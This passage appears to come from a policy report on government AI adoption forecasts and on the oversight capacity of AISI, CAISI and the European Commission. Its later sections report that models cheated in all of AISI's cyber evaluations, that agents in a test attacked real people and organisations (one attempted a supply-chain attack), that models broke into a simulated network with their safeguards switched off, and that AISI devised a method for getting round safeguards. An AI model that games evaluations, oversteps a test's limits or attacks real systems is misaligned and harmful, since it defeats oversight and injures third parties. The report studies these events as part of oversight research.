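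Reform noted that a job is a bundle of tasks and that software may take over only some of them. Viechnicki and Eggers wrote that a task that can be automated won't necessarily be automated soon. The forecasters still published totals that most readers would take as predictions, and phrases such as "could" and "up to" make those totals nearly impossible to refute. Consultants also have a commercial reason to publish large numbers, since they sell the projects that are supposed to produce the savings.

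Newer forecasts follow the same pattern. In *Velocity of Work*, the consulting firm Accenture estimates that generative AI can automate or augment 52% of working hours in the 20 most common federal occupations, but "augment" could mean saving one minute in an hour. Nearly a third of the 250 federal leaders it surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by at least 30% within three years. By comparison, users in the British welfare department's trial reported saving about 4% of their day.

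The second mistake was to treat announcements as deployments. In the extreme case, commentators debated the effects of Estonia's "robot judge" on justice when the courts had no such system. Reporting pilots as adoption is a less obvious form of the same mistake.

These two errors make forecasts too fast. The third makes them too slow, because forecasters who look only at what agencies do miss staff who use AI on their own. Much of Vaintrob's evidence for the gap came from job adverts, federal contracts and officials' remarks, which don't record a caseworker opening a chatbot. Halving every forecast therefore won't fix the errors. Forecasters need separate estimates for staff and for the agency.

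### Starting from past lags and exit rates

A better method starts with how similar projects turned out, which forecasters call a base rate, and then adjusts for what is different this time.

For projects inside agencies, the Brazilian courts provide the most useful figures. Of the 47 unfinished projects followed from 2023 to 2024, 15 went into production and 12 stopped. If the same proportions held every year, this would be the fate of 100 unfinished projects:

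| After | In routine use | Stopped | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 | 26 | 43 |
| 2 years | 46 | 36 | 18 |
| 3 years | 51 | 41 | 8 |

About 56 of every 100 projects would eventually reach routine use. That estimate is probably too high, because the courts gave no update on at least 48 other projects. If all of those were unfinished and were later abandoned, only about 20 of every 100 projects would reach routine use. A forecaster who reads that an agency is developing ten AI tools should therefore expect between two and five to be in use three years later.

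The tools that survive also tend to do less than their pilots suggested. The British housing benefit model was right on 34% to 37% of the claims it flagged, compared with 64% in the pilot, so just over half as often. Copilot's reported saving was 26 minutes a day in a trial without a comparison group and 19 minutes in a trial with one, or about three-quarters as much. Multiplying the lowest survival rate by the lower ratio and the highest by the higher one gives 11% to 37% of the announced benefit after three years. This rule is crude and based on a handful of cases, but it is a much better starting point than assuming 100% of the benefit. Applied to the £36 billion that the British government expects from automation, it gives £4 billion to £13 billion, and even that is generous because departments had not yet costed the projects.

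The method can fail if the comparison is poorly chosen. Reform's own report included a possible base rate in HMRC, which had cut its workforce from 96,000 to 60,000 in the ten years to 2015, partly by moving services online. If Whitehall's administrative posts had declined at the same pace, about 34% would have gone by 2025. That is closer than 60% to the actual fall, but still more than double it. Reform chose HMRC because it was a pioneer, so its cuts were a poor guide to what other departments would do.

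Promises to transform the whole government have a discouraging record. UK Parliament's *Digital transformation in government*, a report by MPs, counts 11 digital strategies in 25 years and no successful transformation. Laplace's rule, a standard formula for small samples, estimates the chance of success as successes plus one, divided by attempts plus two, which gives one in 13, or 8%, for the next strategy. The true chance may be higher, as the MPs set a demanding standard for success and some of the strategies surely improved individual services. But large programmes take a very long time. Britain has been trying to merge its departments' back-office work for 20 years and is still setting up the five centres meant to do it, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Committee oral evidence* (2026).

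### When better models would break the estimate

Base rates work as long as the causes of delay stay the same. Most past delay came from contracts, old data, legal doubts and shortages of skilled staff. A model that writes better summaries doesn't remove any of these, though one that can do the missing staff's work might. If AI agents could reliably connect old systems, clean up records and prepare security documents, the conversion rates from Brazil would be out of date. Viechnicki and Eggers refused to extrapolate past trends for a similar reason, recalling that in about 2005 MIT researchers had been confident that computers would never replace human drivers.

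The most sudden change could come from officials checking fewer AI results. Suppose officials spend an hour on each of 100 cases. With an AI tool, they spend 24 minutes checking each result and an hour redoing each one that is wrong. If 22 results are wrong, the work takes 62 hours instead of 100. If a much better model gets only two wrong, it takes 42 hours. If the agency then decides that the tool is good enough to check only one result in ten, the work takes about four hours, but nearly two wrong results per 100 cases would reach the public unnoticed. The decision to check less would save about 38 hours, compared with 20 from the better model. A manager can make that decision in an afternoon, and past adoption curves would not predict it.

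Past lags are also a poor guide when a supplier adds a model to software an agency already uses, because the agency only has to install an update.

Better coding tools can also make success rates misleading. If prototypes become cheap to build, agencies will start many more of them, and a smaller share will survive. An agency that used to start 100 projects and keep 50 might start 400 and keep 80. Its success rate would fall from 50% to 20% while the number of tools in use rose by more than half, so a forecaster who tracked only the rate would wrongly conclude that adoption was slowing. The time from pilot to general use is a better sign of whether adoption is speeding up. The Home Office needed about 18 months for its asylum summariser. If several agencies start doing the same in six, the old lags no longer apply.

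## What does this mean for governments' capacity to oversee advanced AI?

Oversight capacity is a government's ability to understand, test and constrain AI that others develop or use. Vaintrob argued that a government that can't use advanced AI will struggle to control the companies that build it, and predicted that the US government would fall further behind business in using AI. Agencies have been slow to build AI into their procedures, so it is worth testing whether slow adoption makes oversight harder.

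### The argument for catching up

Vaintrob expects advanced AI to cause emergencies that arrive quickly and are hard to understand. Automated systems might interact in unforeseen ways and disrupt the economy, or a company might release a model that nobody can control. Companies would act with AI's help while regulators still worked at human speed. Agencies could not close this gap once an emergency began, because they need time to hire and vet people, train staff and update sensitive systems.

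Slow adoption by governments would also shift power towards companies. Companies that use AI well earn more money, which buys political influence, and they can also use AI for lobbying. Within government, an office that masters AI early might similarly take over work from offices that don't.

Vaintrob also worries that as pressure to automate keeps growing, an agency that waits may automate in a hurry after a public failure or a change in political priorities. By then it may have fewer suppliers to bargain with, and the models will be more dangerous to deploy untested. Suppose two agencies have equal caseloads. The first lets AI handle 5% of its cases and doubles the share every year, reaching 80% after four years. The second waits four years and then goes straight to 80%. If both systems start with a fault that takes a year to find, it affects 16 times as many cases at the second agency.

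Vaintrob does not recommend fast adoption everywhere, because haste could let whoever controls the government's AI systems steer its decisions, and automated military processes could escalate a conflict. Even steady adoption might make officials too comfortable with the risks. Most of the recommendations, such as hiring technical staff and testing models in-house, are therefore meant to make adoption both faster and safer. Vaintrob also wants to limit AI companies' influence by separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it. In case the US government stays slow, Vaintrob suggests building substitutes elsewhere, including independent auditors and new institutions in countries such as the UK.

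### Did slowness cause the failures?

The agencies that failed worst had software, but better AI would not have helped them because the people who could stop the schemes either ignored warnings or never received them. Lawyers warned the Australian government about income averaging five years before it stopped raising debts that way, and Michigan's appeal judges kept finding faults in fraud cases while the system produced more of them. But these were slow domestic failures, so they are a poor guide to an emergency that unfolds in days.

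In late November 2026, attackers hit the computer systems of DWP, Britain's welfare department. The speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), though investigators were still looking for the cause. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript published by the MP Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Some of the increase may reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI.

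DWP is one of the British government's more active users of AI, but its fraud model, letter scanner and staff chatbots do not protect networks. So Vaintrob's claim about emergencies holds up best as the narrower claim that agencies need modern defences and people who can run them, and that a high general rate of AI use is a poor substitute for either.

The evidence is mixed on how much power AI suppliers have over governments. The US government dropped Anthropic at most civilian agencies within days, which suggests that it does not depend entirely on its suppliers. However, some agencies began deploying Anthropic's newest model soon afterwards because no rival could match it. In Britain, the government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor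 unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, but a lab that relies on them would be in an awkward position if ministers decided to regulate the two firms harshly. Vaintrob lists this kind of dependence as a risk of adopting AI.

The prediction that agencies will rush after waiting too long has hardly been tested. Several agencies in Australia, Britain and the United States did hurry, but because politicians or managers wanted results soon. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a savings target to meet. Britain's DWP gave all its staff Copilot before it had published its evaluation, and US immigration agents scanned faces for months before their agency finished its safeguards.

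Some evidence also suggests that gradual adoption doesn't teach agencies to manage AI. Brazil's courts have run AI projects for years, but their rating of the national platform for auditing models fell as the number of projects grew. Agencies learn from early use only if someone records what happened. Amsterdam kept such records and ended Smart Check before the tool harmed many people.

### What slowness protects, and what it doesn't

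One argument against faster adoption is that a slow start limits the damage from errors that testing misses. Michigan later found about 21,000 false accusations among the automated fraud findings it reviewed from 22 months of operation, or roughly 950 a month. If the state had limited the system to a tenth of its claims for the first year, it would have avoided about 10,000 of those accusations, even if nobody had noticed the fault any sooner.

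That defence covers slowness in applying new software to people, but not slowness in repairing old software, and the same agencies tend to be slow at both. Michigan ran its faulty claims system for 13 years, and the British government still can't say which of its old systems are the most urgent to replace. An agency may lose its records if it postpones a security repair, whereas postponing a chatbot loses it a few minutes of staff time a day.

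Another objection is that using AI and regulating it require different skills. A caseworker who drafts letters with a chatbot does not learn whether the same model could help someone break into a power company. To test that, a government needs engineers who can build a realistic network, persuade the developer to switch off the model's safeguards, and follow the thousands of steps the model takes.

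The skills needed to use AI and to oversee it do overlap for more ordinary systems. An official who has tested DWP's fraud model against a control group knows what to ask a bank or insurer about its own fraud score. Agencies therefore build some oversight skill by using AI, but mainly when they measure the results.

A rough comparison between governments also suggests that the link between using AI and being able to oversee it is weak. In the Turing survey, EU public workers were the least likely to say that their organisation had adopted AI, yet the EU has the strongest legal powers over AI developers. American agencies list thousands of AI projects, but the federal government has no comparable law. The comparison covers too few governments to prove anything, and politics explains much of the difference. But if the ability to oversee AI came mainly from using it, one would expect something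 closer to the opposite pattern.

### Can agencies supervise the AI they already use?

The most direct test is the US inventories, where Brookings found some safeguard information missing for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses.

The 85% figure means that agencies usually put a system to work before documenting its safeguards. It doesn't mean that most of these systems are unsafe or that their agencies broke the rules. Brookings counted a safeguard as missing if the agency described it as still in progress while the system was already in use, so a tool with a finished impact assessment and an unfinished monitoring plan counts the same as a tool with no safeguards. The deadline for the safeguards also hadn't passed when agencies filed these lists.

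Inconsistent answers are more worrying than blank ones, since a blank may only mean late paperwork. Two offices of the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has been used in decisions on early release. Only one office called it high-impact, and neither gave details of safeguards. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that a tool was not high-impact whenever its output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label for tools whose output it said was not the sole basis for a decision.

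These choices matter because the label triggers the safeguards. Brookings found that 32 uses lost their label between the 2024 and 2025 lists, and nine of them were Justice Department tools for law enforcement. One of the nine sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. An official may well read every threat eventually, but a tool that ranks a serious one last can still do harm, even if no decision is based on its output.

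Agencies can do better when they have to. After the April 2026 deadline, Veterans Affairs completed its safeguard entries in a few months. If an agency that large could do this, a lack of knowledge was probably not the main obstacle elsewhere. Staff time and pressure from above seem more important, and several agencies have less staff time than they did, including the Internal Revenue Service, which lost most of the team that oversees its AI. Contractors also worked on most of the deployed systems whose developer is known, so the person who understands how a tool was tested may not work for the government.

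According to Brookings, GAO found that OMB's guidance on AI does not fully address privacy risks, including those involving sensitive data.

### Britain's specialist testers

Some governments have given the hardest part of oversight to small specialist bodies, which have moved faster than the departments around them. The UK set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. By February 2024 it had brought in 23 new researchers and begun testing models before their release, according to its progress reports. Three months later it had more than 30 technical staff, and it now has over 100, according to its website. In the same years, about half the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised went unfilled.

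AISI recruits partly from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. These hires give the institute knowledge that few departments have, but they also raise a fair question about its independence. AISI has published unflattering results about OpenAI's models, which is some reassurance, though a finding that a model is dangerously capable can also be good publicity for its maker.

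AISI's budget is small and was due to shrink. DSIT (2025), the science department that then funded it, planned £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the Treasury announced an additional £120 million. If that is spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have about £100 million a year, around 0.4% of what the British public sector spends on digital technology.

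AISI's best-known result came on 1 December 2026. Its engineers had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, and its quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

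Twelve wins in a row is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a 78% success rate would win all twelve about 5% of the time. The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public version would not necessarily do the same.

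The safeguards caveat deserves less weight than the other two. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for getting round the safeguards of the best-defended systems. It also found in mid-2026 that the leading models anyone can download matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, a freely available model will be able to do the same as GPT-6 Astra within roughly half a year, and no company will be able to block its users.

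AISI thought the UK's hardest cybersecurity test would hold "for a lot longer" before a model passed it, according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI has underestimated the pace of progress before. It measures cyber skill by the length of the tasks, in human expert time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. Three months later it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have exceeded that pace too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

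The Home Office took 18 months to put its asylum summariser into general use. In that time, the tasks would get nearly five times as long under the first estimate and about 14 times as long under the second.

Testing advanced AI has itself become unreliable and risky. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a score may not reflect a model's actual skill. Later that year it disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that others will install. AISI lost control of this test even though it probably knows as much about testing these models as any public body in the world. It published its findings and tightened its security.

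### The American centre and the European Commission

The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and put more emphasis on national security and foreign models. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It and Britain's AISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 the two bodies reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models on cyber skills.

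Its funding has been less secure than AISI's. Brookings mentions a $10 million award to the institute from the Technology Modernization Fund, but this is a one-off award of a kind that agencies generally have to repay, so it is poorly suited to funding permanent expertise.

Unlike the other two, the European Commission can enforce rules on general-purpose models, a power it has had under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

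The Commission has fewer specialists to use these powers. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they cover the whole Act as well as research funding and support for industry. The Commission also sought outside contractors to help with safety testing, for about €9 million. So far the office has produced guidelines and, in July 2025, a code of practice for developers, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. The powers are four months old, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

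| Body | What it can require of developers | Known resources | Main work so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Nothing, since companies cooperate voluntarily | Over 100 technical staff, and £60 million a year before the extra £120 million | Research on more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025, then the Zero Energy tests |
| CAISI (US) | Nothing, since companies cooperate voluntarily | A one-off award of $10 million | Joint tests with AISI of American and Chinese models |
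| European Commission | Information, access for evaluation, changes to a model or its withdrawal | AI Office with more than 125 staff in 2025, most of them on other work | Guidelines and a code of practice, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |

Skill and legal power therefore sit in separate bodies. A government could in principle combine them, but AISI might then lose some of its access. Companies have let the institute examine models with their safeguards off, and they may be less willing to give that access to a body that can fine them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

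### Can a small body make up for slow departments?

A specialist body can get a warning to the top of government quickly. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to Prime Minister Burnham that, though this was highly uncertain, "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs, announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In the Robodebt affair, by contrast, the crucial legal advice had dropped out of the cabinet proposal within months.

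The response to the warning also shows the limits of government oversight. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing, but did not order them to do anything. Byrne complained at the same hearing that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The prime minister answered that he was talking to the companies and that some of them wanted governments to intervene. One of his four proposed principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the labs. For now, such checks depend on the companies' consent or on an international agreement that does not exist yet.

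AISI also can't supervise the AI that departments use. It studies the most advanced models, not the tool that scores housing benefit claims or the one that summarises asylum interviews. Auditors, inspectors, the information regulator and the courts still oversee those tools, usually after they have been running for years, and have had no comparable increase in money or staff. Most of the harm from government AI so far has come from systems that a frontier testing institute would not have studied.

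Government specialists who spot new AI dangers cannot repair other organisations' networks. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result. Each department then has to act on that advice with its own staff and old systems. To use invented figures, if specialists spot 90% of new dangers in time and departments act in time on 30% of the warnings, the government is ready for 27% of the dangers. Perfect specialists would raise that to only 30%, while departments that acted in time twice as often would raise it to 54%. Extra money therefore does more good in departments while they are the slower half.

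The British government seems to be moving partly in that direction. After the attack on DWP, Burnham asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, and the October Budget included £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. A bill before Parliament would require essential services such as energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would increase fines for those that cut corners. It does not yet cover government services, but ministers have promised an amendment that commits them to review whether it should.
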